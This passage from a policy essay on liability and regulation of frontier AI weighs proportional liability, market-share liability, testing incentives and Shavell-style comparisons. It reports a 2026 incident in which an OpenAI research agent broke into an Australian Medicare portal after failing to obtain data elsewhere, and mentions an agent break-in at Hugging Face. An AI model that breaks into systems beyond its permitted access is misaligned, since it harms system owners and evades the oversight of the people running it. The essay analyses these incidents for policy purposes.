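A strict liability bill in Rhode Island, S0358, would also require victims to prove that the model injured them, though not that the developer was careless. The developer would have to compensate people other than the model's users if the model did something that would be negligence or intentional wrongdoing if a human did it. The bill was pending when AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* described it.

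### Paying in proportion to the probability

The most direct repair is *proportional liability*. Let *q* be the probability that the model made the difference and *H* the harm. Under the usual standard, the developer pays *H* if *q* is above 50% and nothing otherwise. Under proportional liability, it always pays

*q × H*.

For the ten attacks, the developer would pay $3 billion if *q* was 30% and $6 billion if *q* was 60%, which matches the expected harm the developer caused. In either case, a safeguard that prevented three of those attacks would save the developer $3 billion, the same amount it would save society.

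Small errors in *q* would also matter less. If one jury puts *q* at 45% and another at 55%, the damages over the ten attacks differ by $10 billion under the usual standard and by $1 billion under proportional liability.

Proportional liability would require courts to estimate the probability that the model caused the harm in every case, and it would make far more cases worth bringing. Even a 5% chance that the model caused a $1 billion attack would support a $50 million claim. Courts could reject claims below some minimum probability, such as 10%, but then developers would pay nothing for those harms. Proportional liability also awards individual victims the wrong amount. If the probability is 30%, a victim whom the model did harm recovers only 30% of her loss, and so does a victim who would have suffered the attack anyway.

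Some American courts already do something similar in medical cases. If a doctor's late diagnosis reduces a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 25%, a court may award 15% of the damages for the patient's death. No American court seems to have applied proportional liability to an AI developer.

### Dividing the damages by market share

*Market-share liability* comes from lawsuits over DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer many years later. Many companies had sold the same drug, and the daughters usually couldn't prove which company had made the DES their mothers took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court let a plaintiff sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its share unless it could prove that it hadn't made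 the drug that injured her.

A company with 20% of the market would pay about 20% of the damages in every case. Over many cases, it would pay roughly the same total as if it had paid full damages in only the 20% of cases it caused.

Lior thinks the doctrine would suit AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some injuries may appear only years later. She also expects it to encourage developers to keep better records, since they could use them to show that their models weren't involved. But she acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use the doctrine outside the DES cases, partly because it requires nearly identical products.

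That requirement is a serious obstacle for AI. Every company's DES was equally dangerous, but one AI developer may block most requests for help with an attack while another blocks very few. If they had equal market shares, they would pay the same damages. If the first developer had half the market and prevented ten attacks, it would save only half the damages from those attacks, and its rivals would save the rest. Market share is also hard to calculate for a model that anyone can download and copy for free.

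Market-share liability would help the power company only if it already knew that the attacker had used some model and couldn't have succeeded without one. Lior mentions proposals to use the doctrine for autonomous vehicles, but no court seems to have applied it to AI.

### Shifting the burden of proof and requiring logs

A court can also make the defendant prove that it *didn't* cause the harm. California's supreme court did this in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), after a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard. The court cited the defendant's culpability and the plaintiffs' difficult position.

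Shifting the burden of proof changes nothing if good evidence shows that *q* is 30%, because the developer can prove that its model probably didn't matter and still pays nothing. But when neither side has much evidence, the shift makes the developer pay for all ten attacks, including those in which its model made no difference. This overcharges the developer but gives it a strong reason to find out how people use its models.

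The European Union has come closest to applying this to AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as a response to how hard it is for people harmed by AI to obtain evidence. The directive covers software and lets a court presume causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that causation is likely. It compensates only individuals, so a power company couldn't use it. The EU also considered a separate AI Liability Directive but never adopted it.

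A legislature could instead require developers to log how people use their models and keep the records for several years. In the power company's case, a log might show which weakness the model found, and the attacker's questions might show how much he already knew. That could be much better evidence than a vague estimate of 30% or 60%. Without a requirement, a developer may prefer not to keep records that plaintiffs could use against it.

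But logging would take some privacy from millions of innocent users and give thieves a valuable new target. Logs also wouldn't cover models run from published weights, so careful criminals would have another reason to use those. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but it defines these mostly by their use, such as in hiring or medical devices, so the requirement usually wouldn't cover an attacker's conversations with a general-purpose chatbot.

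### Which harms the advocates can trace

Weil's main answer is that AI harms are easier to trace than the harms from climate change, which *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his article, calls "diffuse and hard-to-trace". The comparison is fair for accidents in which an AI system acts on its own. OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in, so nobody has to ask whether a human attacker could have done it with public guides. The same is true of Weil's example of a system that deceives people into joining a clinical trial.

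The answer is much weaker when a terrorist builds a biological weapon with a model's help. He might have found the same information in textbooks, and he might die or destroy his computer before anyone could learn what he had asked the model. Testers can't safely let volunteers build the weapon to see how many succeed without the model, so they would have to estimate *q* from easier tasks.

Courts could make up for some of the cases that victims can't prove by multiplying the damages of the few who can prove theirs, as in the older argument for punitive damages. But if every victim can show only a 30% chance that the AI system caused the harm, none of them wins, and there are no damages to multiply. Weil's proposal to award punitive damages for uninsurable risks has the same limitation, because a plaintiff must first prove that the model caused the smaller accident.

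## Whether the threat of lawsuits discourages looking for danger

A victim's best evidence about an AI system often comes from the developer's tests and logs, so a developer that expects lawsuits may prefer not to run or keep them. Critics worry that liability could make catastrophes more likely by discouraging the people who know most about AI from finding out what might go wrong.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability, but he argues that the threat of lawsuits can discourage companies from looking for danger. Any company with a dangerous product already has some reason not to look closely, because bad news can hurt its reputation and attract scrutiny. Lawsuits give it another reason. A record of careful testing can help the company show that it took reasonable care, but it can also help a plaintiff prove that the product caused her injury. It may also show that the company knew of the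 danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan cites older work on toxic substances by the legal scholars Margaret Berger, who explained why a manufacturer might rationally decide not to test its products, and Wendy Wagner, who traced part of the problem to the rule that victims must prove causation.

He thinks the problem is worse for AI for two reasons. First, makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods also answer to federal agencies that can demand tests and reports, while AI developers face nothing comparable. Second, society depends on AI developers to discover dangers that nobody understands well yet, such as a model evading human control.

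### When a test doesn't pay

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden flaw. If it does, the expected harm from releasing it is $1 billion. A $10 million test would find the flaw, and a $100 million repair would then cut the expected harm to $200 million.

Without the test, the expected harm is 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million. With it, the total expected cost is $40 million: $10 million for the test, plus a 10% chance of spending $100 million on the repair and still doing $200 million of harm. The test is therefore worth $60 million to society.

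A strictly liable developer that always had to pay for the harm it caused would run the test, because it would bear all these costs itself. But suppose victims can prove causation for all of the harm with the test records and for only 30% of it without them. A developer that doesn't test expects to pay $30 million, while one that tests expects to spend $40 million, so it doesn't test. If plaintiffs couldn't use the records, a developer that tests would expect to spend only $26 million, so it would test.

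With these figures, the developer tests only if victims could prove more than 40% of the harm without its records. If they could prove less than 30%, liability discourages testing more than no liability would. A developer that never paid for harm would lose only the $10 million cost of the test, and might run it to reassure customers, though it would have little financial reason to repair what it found. A strictly liable developer would lose $30 million by testing if victims could prove only 10% of the harm without the records. The objection is therefore strongest for harms that outsiders can hardly trace, such as a terrorist's use of a model, and weakest for accidents that leave plenty of other evidence.

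### Which liability rule is worse

Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse under negligence in one respect and worse under strict liability in another.

Under negligence, evidence of what the developer knew helps a plaintiff prove carelessness. Strict liability removes the need for that proof, but Ramakrishnan considers it only a partial solution, because the same evidence can still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but he thinks compensation for the remaining losses would often give companies too little reason to be careful. Abolishing punitive damages would also remove the part of Weil's proposal that deals with uninsurable risks.

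Under strict liability, evidence that the model can cause harm hurts the developer more than it would under negligence, because a plaintiff who proves causation has won most of her case. Under negligence, a developer can benefit from looking for danger. In the example, a developer that tests and repairs the model might persuade a court that it was careful and owe nothing for the remaining harm, so it would expect to spend only $20 million. If the court would consider it careless not to test, skipping the test would cost $30 million, so the developer would test. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection from bankruptcy.

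But if the court would excuse a developer for not testing, because nobody had thought to look for this kind of flaw, the developer would owe no damages for skipping the test. Negligence law therefore gives developers more reason to test for familiar dangers than for new ones. Courts can demand more than an industry's usual practice, though. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none.

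Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing would leave no logs, which would make the developer harder to sue under either rule. Under negligence, the developer must weigh this advantage against the risk that a jury will find the publication careless. He says strict liability creates no opposing risk, which seems too strong, because publishing could also increase the harm that victims can prove. If offering the model as a logged service would cause $100 million of harm, 60% of it provable, a strictly liable developer would expect to pay $60 million. If publishing would triple the harm but make only 10% of it provable, the developer would expect to pay $30 million and would prefer to publish. But if victims could still prove 30% of the harm, it would expect to pay $90 million and would keep the weights private.

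### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits can also force companies to reveal what they know. Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. Ramakrishnan cites Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found that lawyers for injured drivers helped start vehicle recalls. He also quotes a summary of several studies in which a lawsuit's damage to a company's reputation deterred the company more than the money it had to pay.

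In one of the first lawsuits over chatbots, the Raine family alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up a model's launch to beat Google by one day, squeezing months of planned safety testing into a week. Another complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board while knowing that the tests had been cut short. No court has decided whether these claims are true. In its answer to the Raine complaint, OpenAI cites a safety scorecard it had published, so safety records can help the defence too.

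The legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that negligence reveals more of this information than strict liability, because a plaintiff who must prove carelessness has to investigate the company. Ramakrishnan thinks this argument has some merit but still favours his malfunction rule, under which some plaintiffs would not need to investigate. He thinks it may be wrong to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public, and he expects many plaintiffs to investigate anyway in the hope of larger damages.

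Still, a court can't order a company to hand over the results of a test it never ran. The documents usually emerge only after somebody has been hurt, and a private settlement may keep them secret. Fear of reputational damage gives a company a reason to be careful, but also a reason to hide its mistakes. In cyber insurance, lawyers responded to the risk of disclosure by limiting what investigators wrote down.

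Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that good safety records would reduce a responsible developer's legal costs. They rely partly on research by Decker and Rauhut on nuclear security, in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records can greatly reduce an operator's liability. This is useful evidence about how legal professionals see such records, but it comes from an industry whose regulator already requires a great deal of testing, so it is less informative about a developer that can choose whether to look for danger.

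Kierans and colleagues also describe a failure to look for danger that didn't depend on lawsuits. Before the Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while operators formally complied with the rules. So neither removing liability nor adopting poorly designed regulations would guarantee that developers looked for danger.

### Mock jurors and written risk analyses

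Companies would have good reason to avoid studying their risks if juries punished them for doing so. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this by giving almost 500 people eligible for jury service a car accident case to consider. In some versions, the manufacturer had compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefits and decided against it, while in others it had done no such analysis.

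The analysis didn't protect the company from punitive damages, even when it was sound and the improvement wasn't worth its cost. In one summary of the results, Viscusi reports that such analyses made punitive awards more frequent. Elsewhere he claims only that a sound analysis didn't make them less likely. Either result is bad for the economic model of liability, in which a careful company is supposed to make this comparison.

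The experiment also varied the value that the company placed on a human life. The mock jurors awarded higher damages against the company when it used a higher value. A jury concerned with safety should do the opposite, because a company that uses a higher value will pay for more safety improvements. Viscusi attributes the result to jurors using the company's figure as a starting point for the award.

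Viscusi sees the same behaviour in real trials. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analysed the risk of such fires and the cost of changing the design. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a minivan's rear door opened in a crash and a six-year-old boy was thrown out. A stronger latch would have cost $100,000 for new tooling and 50 cents per vehicle. He thinks jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with the child's life, when they should compare the total cost with the small chance of a death.

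The jury in the Chrysler case may instead have been punishing concealment. The family's lawyers accused the company of deciding it was cheaper to conceal the defect and fight the lawsuits than to admit the problem and fix it. If that was the jury's reason, the verdict gave other companies a reason to be more open.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun considered the experimental result unsurprising given the public anger over the Ford Pinto. Ford had used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 safety change to each car.

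In a later experiment by Viscusi (2002), mock jurors again punished companies for weighing risk against cost, but the size of the awards depended on how the company presented its analysis at trial. A good defence lawyer might therefore reduce the awards. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports similar penalties, but it also used almost 500 jurors, possibly the same ones, so it may not be an independent test.

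Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticises the wider programme of Exxon-funded jury research to which Viscusi contributed. Many of the experiments gave mock jurors short case summaries that heavily favoured the plaintiff. Vidmar also points out that punitive awards are rare. Florida's state courts made about 23 a year between 1989 and 1998, and only about 7% of those were in product liability cases.

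Rare awards can still influence companies if they are large enough, but these experiments measured what jurors do, not how companies respond. They also concerned a company that studied a known risk and did not fix it. Jurors might treat a developer much better if it found a flaw and repaired it, or warned the public. The findings suggest that developers' lawyers will discourage written comparisons of costs and lives more than they discourage testing. That would still be harmful, because a developer that never makes the comparison may skip precautions that are well worth their cost.

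### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

A breach of an Australian government website in 2026 shows how much can depend on a developer's willingness to look for dangers and disclose them. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. On June 19, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. It read internal program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

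OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed the public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness and closed the portal on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on September 19.

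OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's e-mail. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff saw it as "a technical situation" and so contacted their technical counterparts.

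The case supports Ramakrishnan's premise that outsiders depend on developers for information. If OpenAI hadn't searched its own records, the Australian government would probably have had nobody to sue. But there seems to be no public evidence that fear of lawsuits caused the delay. Staff may just have been slow, cautious or embarrassed. The government also had reasons to keep quiet, and its security chief for Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed.

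OpenAI's later behaviour is some evidence against the strongest version of the objection. It told Parliament that it had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day on computing for the review. A company concerned only with avoiding lawsuits probably wouldn't search for potential plaintiffs on that scale. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review followed the revelations about Hugging Face, when the company was under intense public pressure. OpenAI might have searched less willingly if nobody had known about the first break-in.

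OpenAI also began to report faster. KBC says the company alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. Public anger seems to have changed the company's practice without any change in liability law. Since the Medicare breach did little harm, OpenAI had little reason to fear a large damages award. A developer that discovered its model had helped cause billions of dollars of harm would be much more tempted to stay silent.

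No study seems to have compared similar AI developers under different liability rules, or before and after a rule changed, to see how thoroughly they looked for danger. Researchers would need such a comparison to measure the effect of liability.

### Making silence more expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that could give developers better incentives. For example, a developer that harmed someone and failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident could owe extra damages to the victim or the government.

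Suppose an agent does $10 million of damage to a company that has a 10% chance of learning who was responsible. If the developer reports the incident, it pays $10 million. If it stays silent, it expects to pay $1 million. To make reporting cheaper, a penalty for silence would have to raise the total the developer pays if caught to more than $100 million. At $100 million, the punitive damages would be nine times the compensation, about the highest ratio the Supreme Court usually allows. If the chance of discovery were 5%, the total would have to exceed $200 million. A fine might avoid this limit, but no penalty that depends on a successful lawsuit can work if the victim never finds out who was responsible.

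Ramakrishnan also suggests extra damages when a developer causes harm without having hired independent experts to investigate that kind of risk. A court can check whether the developer hired experts more easily than it can decide what the developer should have discovered. In the earlier testing example, doubling the damages would raise the cost of not looking from $30 million to $60 million, so the developer would pay for the $10 million test. But a developer could choose an undemanding evaluator, so the court would have to examine how independent the evaluator was.

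Extra damages would matter little to a company that a catastrophe had already bankrupted, so Ramakrishnan suggests making directors and senior officers personally liable if the company had employed no independent investigators. Their fortunes wouldn't come close to covering the harm, but the threat of losing them might still persuade directors and officers to hire investigators. A director with $100 million who saw a 0.1% chance of losing it all would have an expected loss of $100,000. She could avoid that by having the company pay for investigators, at little cost to herself. The law would probably have to stop the company from buying insurance that paid the damages for her.

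Another of his proposals would penalise a developer, and make its directors personally liable, if the developer caused a catastrophe that a precaution used by a comparable rival would plausibly have prevented. Developers would then have to keep up with their rivals' safety work, which would help spread known precautions but wouldn't give anyone much reason to investigate a danger the whole industry was ignoring.

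Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough, and wants the law to require investigation before harm occurs. Requiring incident reports would be a smaller step in that direction, and California already requires leading developers to report some incidents. Australia is considering a similar duty for cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI says it would support one. Unlike extra damages, a reporting duty doesn't depend on a victim knowing enough to sue.

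A duty to report known incidents could still reward a developer for not knowing about them. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened, and the e-mail followed 29 days later. Immediate reporting from August 12 would have removed only those 29 days from the 83-day delay. To shorten the first 54 days, the law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents. Kwon told Parliament that OpenAI now does this in real time during training.

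Legislators would also have to decide whether plaintiffs could use the reports in court. Allowing this would give developers a reason to write as little as the law required, but forbidding it might deprive victims of their only good evidence. A compromise would let plaintiffs use the facts of an incident, such as what an agent did and when, but not the developer's later analysis of what went wrong. Engineers could then write frankly about their mistakes, and victims could still show who had harmed them.

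## Regulation in advance as the alternative

A legal duty to test models and report incidents works even if no victim sues. Many critics of liability therefore want governments to rely mainly on regulation that applies before harm occurs. But regulators also make mistakes, so weaknesses in liability law don't by themselves show that regulation would do better.

### Shavell's four tests

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two approaches using four questions:

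- Does a public authority know more about the risk than the people who create it?
- Could those people pay for all the harm they might do?
- Would anyone actually sue them?
- How much does each system cost to run?

Shavell concluded that society is broadly right to leave the typical accident mainly to liability and to regulate directly many serious hazards to health and the environment. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives an example of each. When people cut down trees in their yards, the threat of a lawsuit is a cheaper way to make them careful than a permit system. For air pollution, well-designed rules are cheaper than having every victim take every polluter to court.

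**Knowledge.** AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does. This favours liability, because a company that expects to pay for accidents can choose its own safeguards. But a government may know more about some dangers. For example, it may know which terrorist groups are trying to make biological weapons. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) considers a regulator with information that companies lack about the possible harm. If the companies underestimate the harm, a rule can correct their mistake.

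Developers may also misjudge the danger of their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about something like the *winner's curse*, the tendency of an auction's winner to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. If five developers estimate the danger of similar models, the one with the lowest estimate may release its model first, even if its estimate is the least accurate. Liability doesn't deter a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe. Weil replies that compulsory insurance would add the insurer as a more cautious decision-maker.

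A regulator can make a developer investigate without knowing which safeguards work. Judged on knowledge alone, liability is therefore the better tool in 2026 for choosing safeguards, and regulation is the better tool for making sure that somebody looks for danger.

**Ability to pay.** Regulation has a clear advantage when the harm would exceed a developer's assets. In an earlier example, a $1 billion precaution against a $7 trillion harm was worth $3.5 billion to society but only $700 million to a developer worth $1.4 trillion. Suppose a rule requires the precaution, and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a developer that omits it. Any fine above $2 billion would make it cheaper to comply. The developer could easily pay such a fine, which has to be large relative to the cost of the precaution but not to the harm.

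When a criminal uses a model, the victim may be unable to sue successfully, either because they never learn which model was used or because they can't prove that it made a difference. This favours regulation, especially for models whose weights anyone can download. Liability works better when a developer's own agents cause an accident that leaves plenty of evidence, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

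Regulators have to check companies whether or not anything goes wrong, but a court examines a company's care only after an accident. Shavell (2012) shows that this makes negligence liability cheaper to enforce than regulation. Because courts examine fewer cases, they can also sensibly examine each one in more detail than a regulator would.

With so few leading developers, the cost of inspections is a weak argument against regulation. Suppose inspecting each of five developers costs $20 million a year, or $100 million in total. If the chance of a catastrophe that leads to a $1 billion trial is 0.1% each year, the expected cost of the trial is only $1 million a year, so liability is much cheaper to run. But if the catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $5 billion a year, and the inspections would cover their cost by reducing it by 2%.

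The risk that a developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe strongly favours regulation, as does the difficulty of suing over many kinds of misuse. Liability has the advantage for smaller accidents that victims can trace to a developer, because the developer can pay for them and usually knows best how to prevent them.

### Using both

Shavell's model in the second paper also shows why a government might want both. Let *r* be the chance that victims successfully sue after an accident. As before, *x* is spending on care, *H* is the harm and *A* is the developer's assets. Under liability alone, the developer minimises

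*x + p(x) × r × min(H, A)*,

where *min(H, A)* is whichever of the two is smaller. It takes too little care if *r* is below 1 or the harm exceeds its assets. The regulator has a different problem, because it knows the average harm that models could do but not the harm from each one. It has to set the same standard for every developer, which is too strict for the safer models and too lenient for the more dangerous ones.

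Suppose an accident with one developer's model would do $3 billion of harm, and an accident with another developer's model would do $40 billion. The last two columns of the table give the cost to society, which is the cost of testing plus the expected harm.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of accident | Cost to society, $3 billion harm | Cost to society, $40 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
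| None | $0 | 1% | $30 million | $400 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $210 million |
| Thorough | $30 million | 0.25% | $37.5 million | $130 million |
| Exhaustive | $70 million | 0.125% | $73.75 million | $120 million |

Ideally, the first developer would do basic testing and the second exhaustive testing, at a total cost to society of $145 million. If victims always sued successfully and both developers could pay, liability alone would achieve this.

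Now suppose victims' lawsuits succeed only half the time. Under liability alone, the first developer does no testing and the second does thorough testing, for a total cost to society of $160 million. If a regulator instead requires the same testing from both, its best choice is thorough testing, which costs society $167.5 million. Combining liability with a rule that requires only basic testing lowers the cost to $155 million, because the rule makes the first developer do basic testing and the threat of lawsuits still leads the second to do thorough testing.

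When the government uses both regulation and liability, it can set a lower standard than it would need without liability. But this advantage disappears if liability is too weak. If the second developer has only $10 billion, the threat of lawsuits leads it to do only basic testing. The best rule is then to require thorough testing from both developers, and adding liability changes nothing. Liability may be too weak in this way for the largest AI risks, because even a rich developer could pay for only a small part of the harm.

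A regulator dealing with a handful of AI developers could improve on this model by giving each its own requirements. It would have to learn how their AI systems differ, which is another reason to make developers disclose their test results.

### When nobody knows what a court will demand

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in the published version of the 1987 paper, give a different reason for combining the two approaches. Their argument applies even if every victim sues and every developer can pay. Under negligence, a developer may not know how much care a court will require. Let *L(x)* be the expected harm when it spends *x* on care, and *R(x)* the chance that the court will demand more than *x*. The developer minimises

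*x + R(x)L(x)*.

Spending more on precautions reduces both the expected harm and the developer's chance of having to pay for it. The wish to avoid paying can lead a developer to spend too much if it has a fairly good idea of what the court will demand. If the court's standard is very uncertain, spending a little more hardly changes the chance of being found negligent, so the developer tends to spend too little.

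Suppose expected harm is $100 million if the developer spends nothing on safety, $70 million if it spends $10 million, $50 million if it spends $20 million and $42 million if it spends $30 million. The best choice for society is to spend $20 million. But if there is a 25% chance that a court would demand $30 million, spending $20 million would cost the developer $32.5 million, including expected damages, so it spends $30 million to avoid liability.

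If there is instead a 75% chance that the court will demand nothing and a 25% chance that it will demand $80 million, the average demand is still $20 million. But the developer now does best by spending nothing, which leaves it with expected damages of $25 million.

A regulator could respond by requiring the developer to spend at least $10 million. In the model, the court will then never accept less than that minimum, and the relative chances of stricter standards stay the same. In the example, the only standard left is $80 million. The developer would rather pay for the harm than spend that much, so it bears the whole expected loss and chooses to spend $20 million, which is the best amount for society, even though the rule requires only half of it.

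This depends heavily on how courts respond to the rule. If a court that would have demanded nothing accepts the new minimum, a developer that spends $10 million still has a 75% chance of escaping liability, and it spends no more. The rule still helps in that case, but much less. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also found that the original argument needed an additional assumption, though they considered it mild.

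Kolstad and colleagues use genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of high uncertainty about the legal standard, and car accidents as an example of low uncertainty. Frontier AI is much closer to genetic engineering, since courts have hardly begun to say what care its developers owe. A modest regulatory minimum could therefore make developers more careful. If courts later settle on a clear standard, the same minimum could make developers spend too much on precautions.

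Another reason to combine liability with regulation is that no payment can fully compensate a person who dies. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence liability alone can lead to the wrong precautions when compensation is only partial. Its model concerns victims who can limit their own exposure to the danger, so it fits people deciding whether to use a medical chatbot better than people caught in an AI catastrophe.

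### The exchange in Lawfare

In May 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung wrote that if they had to choose between regulation and tort law for frontier AI, they would probably choose regulation. They gave tort law only a supporting role.

Besides the problems of insolvency and causation, critics of liability after the fact point out that tort law develops slowly. A case can take years or decades, and most claims settle, so judges get few chances to explain what developers must do. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for a very large harm because they consider "enormous" liability unfair. This would weaken deterrence even if the company could pay.

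But van der Merwe and colleagues also saw advantages in keeping tort law once regulation is in place. A court can decide what care was reasonable in a particular case without waiting for an agency to update its rules. A company would have more trouble influencing judges in many states than officials in one agency. And the prospect of paying damages gives a developer another reason to obey rules when officials can't easily check compliance.

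Weil replied in August that liability should be the centrepiece. His main argument was that it deals directly with the externality, by making developers pay for risks they now impose on other people. He also argued that regulators know too little to write good rules. An agency that writes detailed rules has to know which precautions are worth their cost and keep the rules up to date. Weil wrote that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so only a worldwide ban on models above a certain capability level could guarantee safety through rules. He argued that rules are good at making companies adopt established practices but bad at making them search for better ones, which he thinks strict liability would do.

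Weil accepted that some rules would clearly be worth their cost, but thought developers would very likely follow the same practices anyway if they expected to pay for the harm. This is reasonable for harms they can afford, but a developer worth $1.4 trillion would refuse to take the $1 billion precaution against a $7 trillion harm. Weil needs punitive damages to give the developer a reason to take it, so his case against regulation depends on juries and courts making those awards effective.

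Weil's better answer to the slowness of courts was that a legislature could announce the liability rules in advance. But a legislature that can pass such a law could also pass safety rules. Tort law's advantage as a stopgap is therefore mainly limited to the law that courts already apply, which is mostly negligence.

The two sides also disagreed about nuclear power. Van der Merwe and colleagues cited the Price-Anderson Act as an example of Congress changing liability law. Weil objected that strict safety rules, tightened after 1974, had almost entirely stifled nuclear development in the United States, though nuclear power is much safer than coal or gas. He added that engineers at least know how to make a nuclear plant safe. The example shows that regulation can prevent accidents while severely holding back the technology it governs. It is weaker evidence that today's regulators could write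 equally effective rules for AI.

### How the positions have changed

Ramakrishnan briefly moved closer to Weil's position. In a September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", he argued that detailed regulation might be premature because understanding of AI safety was still at an early stage and highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged.

In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan revises this view. He writes that understanding is still at an early stage, but the dangerous capabilities "are now emerging". He considers liability by itself "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", mainly because it can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing danger and can't deter harms that would bankrupt them. He would keep liability and have courts improve negligence law while legislatures urgently create a strong system of regulation.

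The law would require developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create. Government officials or independent private experts would have the power to check that they did so properly. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2025 essay he wrote with Dean Ball, which describes a wide range of possible rules. The lightest would make developers disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous new capabilities. The strictest would resemble nuclear safety regulation, with officials closely involved in a company's work.

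This partly answers Weil's argument about knowledge. Ramakrishnan and Ball think the main task of regulation, at least for now, may be to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. Officials who don't know how to prevent a model from escaping human control can still require its developer to study whether it could. But they will eventually have to decide whether the results are good enough for the developer to continue, and then they will face the problem Weil describes.

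In 2026, Ramakrishnan still cited Weil as holding the opposite view, but in practice they are closer than their conclusions suggest. Weil calls his insurance requirement a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation, because a developer without insurance or enough capital couldn't deploy its model. He has also suggested some direct regulation of models with published weights, as well as security rules and government help to protect developers from hackers working for foreign states. They still disagree about whether to rely mainly on liability or on regulation, and about whether a developer that took every reasonable precaution should pay for harm its model causes.

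### Research that every developer could use

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, describes a problem that liability can't solve even if every victim sues and every developer can pay. Safety research is a *public good*. Many developers can use the same discovery without using it up, and it is hard to keep secret once somebody uses it, so the developer that pays for the research receives only part of the benefit.

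Suppose a $100 million research project would reduce the expected damages of each of five developers by $30 million. It would save them $150 million in total, but no developer would pay $100 million to save itself $30 million. Without liability, they would save nothing, so liability gives them some reason to do the research, but not enough. Weil thinks private philanthropy can continue to help, alongside prizes and subsidies.

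A regulator could require each developer to contribute $20 million to a shared project. Each would then spend $20 million and save $30 million. But ordinary safety rules wouldn't solve the problem, since a developer could meet a testing requirement without doing any research that others could use. Somebody would also have to choose the projects, and the government could choose badly whether it subsidized them or made developers pay.

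This concession limits Weil's earlier argument that strict liability makes developers search for better safeguards. The argument is strongest when a safeguard mainly protects the developer's own model and rivals can't easily copy it. But rivals could probably easily copy basic research on how to control advanced AI and use it to make their own models safer.

Weil also doubts that liability would do much to control governments. The law often protects them from lawsuits, and officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect that the treasury will pay damages. If a government took over the leading AI companies, liability would lose most of its effect. Many safety rules would too, because the government would be regulating itself.

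Foreign developers are a problem for both liability and regulation. If one country adopts strict liability or expensive safety rules, development may move elsewhere. A foreign company that hurts people in that country could still lose in court there, but the victims might collect nothing if the company kept its assets at home. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's liability judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Regulators would need similar agreements to inspect a foreign company before an accident.

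### How rules can fail

A test that an agency requires may become useless when developers start building a different kind of model, and the agency may need years to replace the test. A broad rule, such as a duty to take reasonable precautions, lasts longer but gives developers no clearer guidance than negligence law does.

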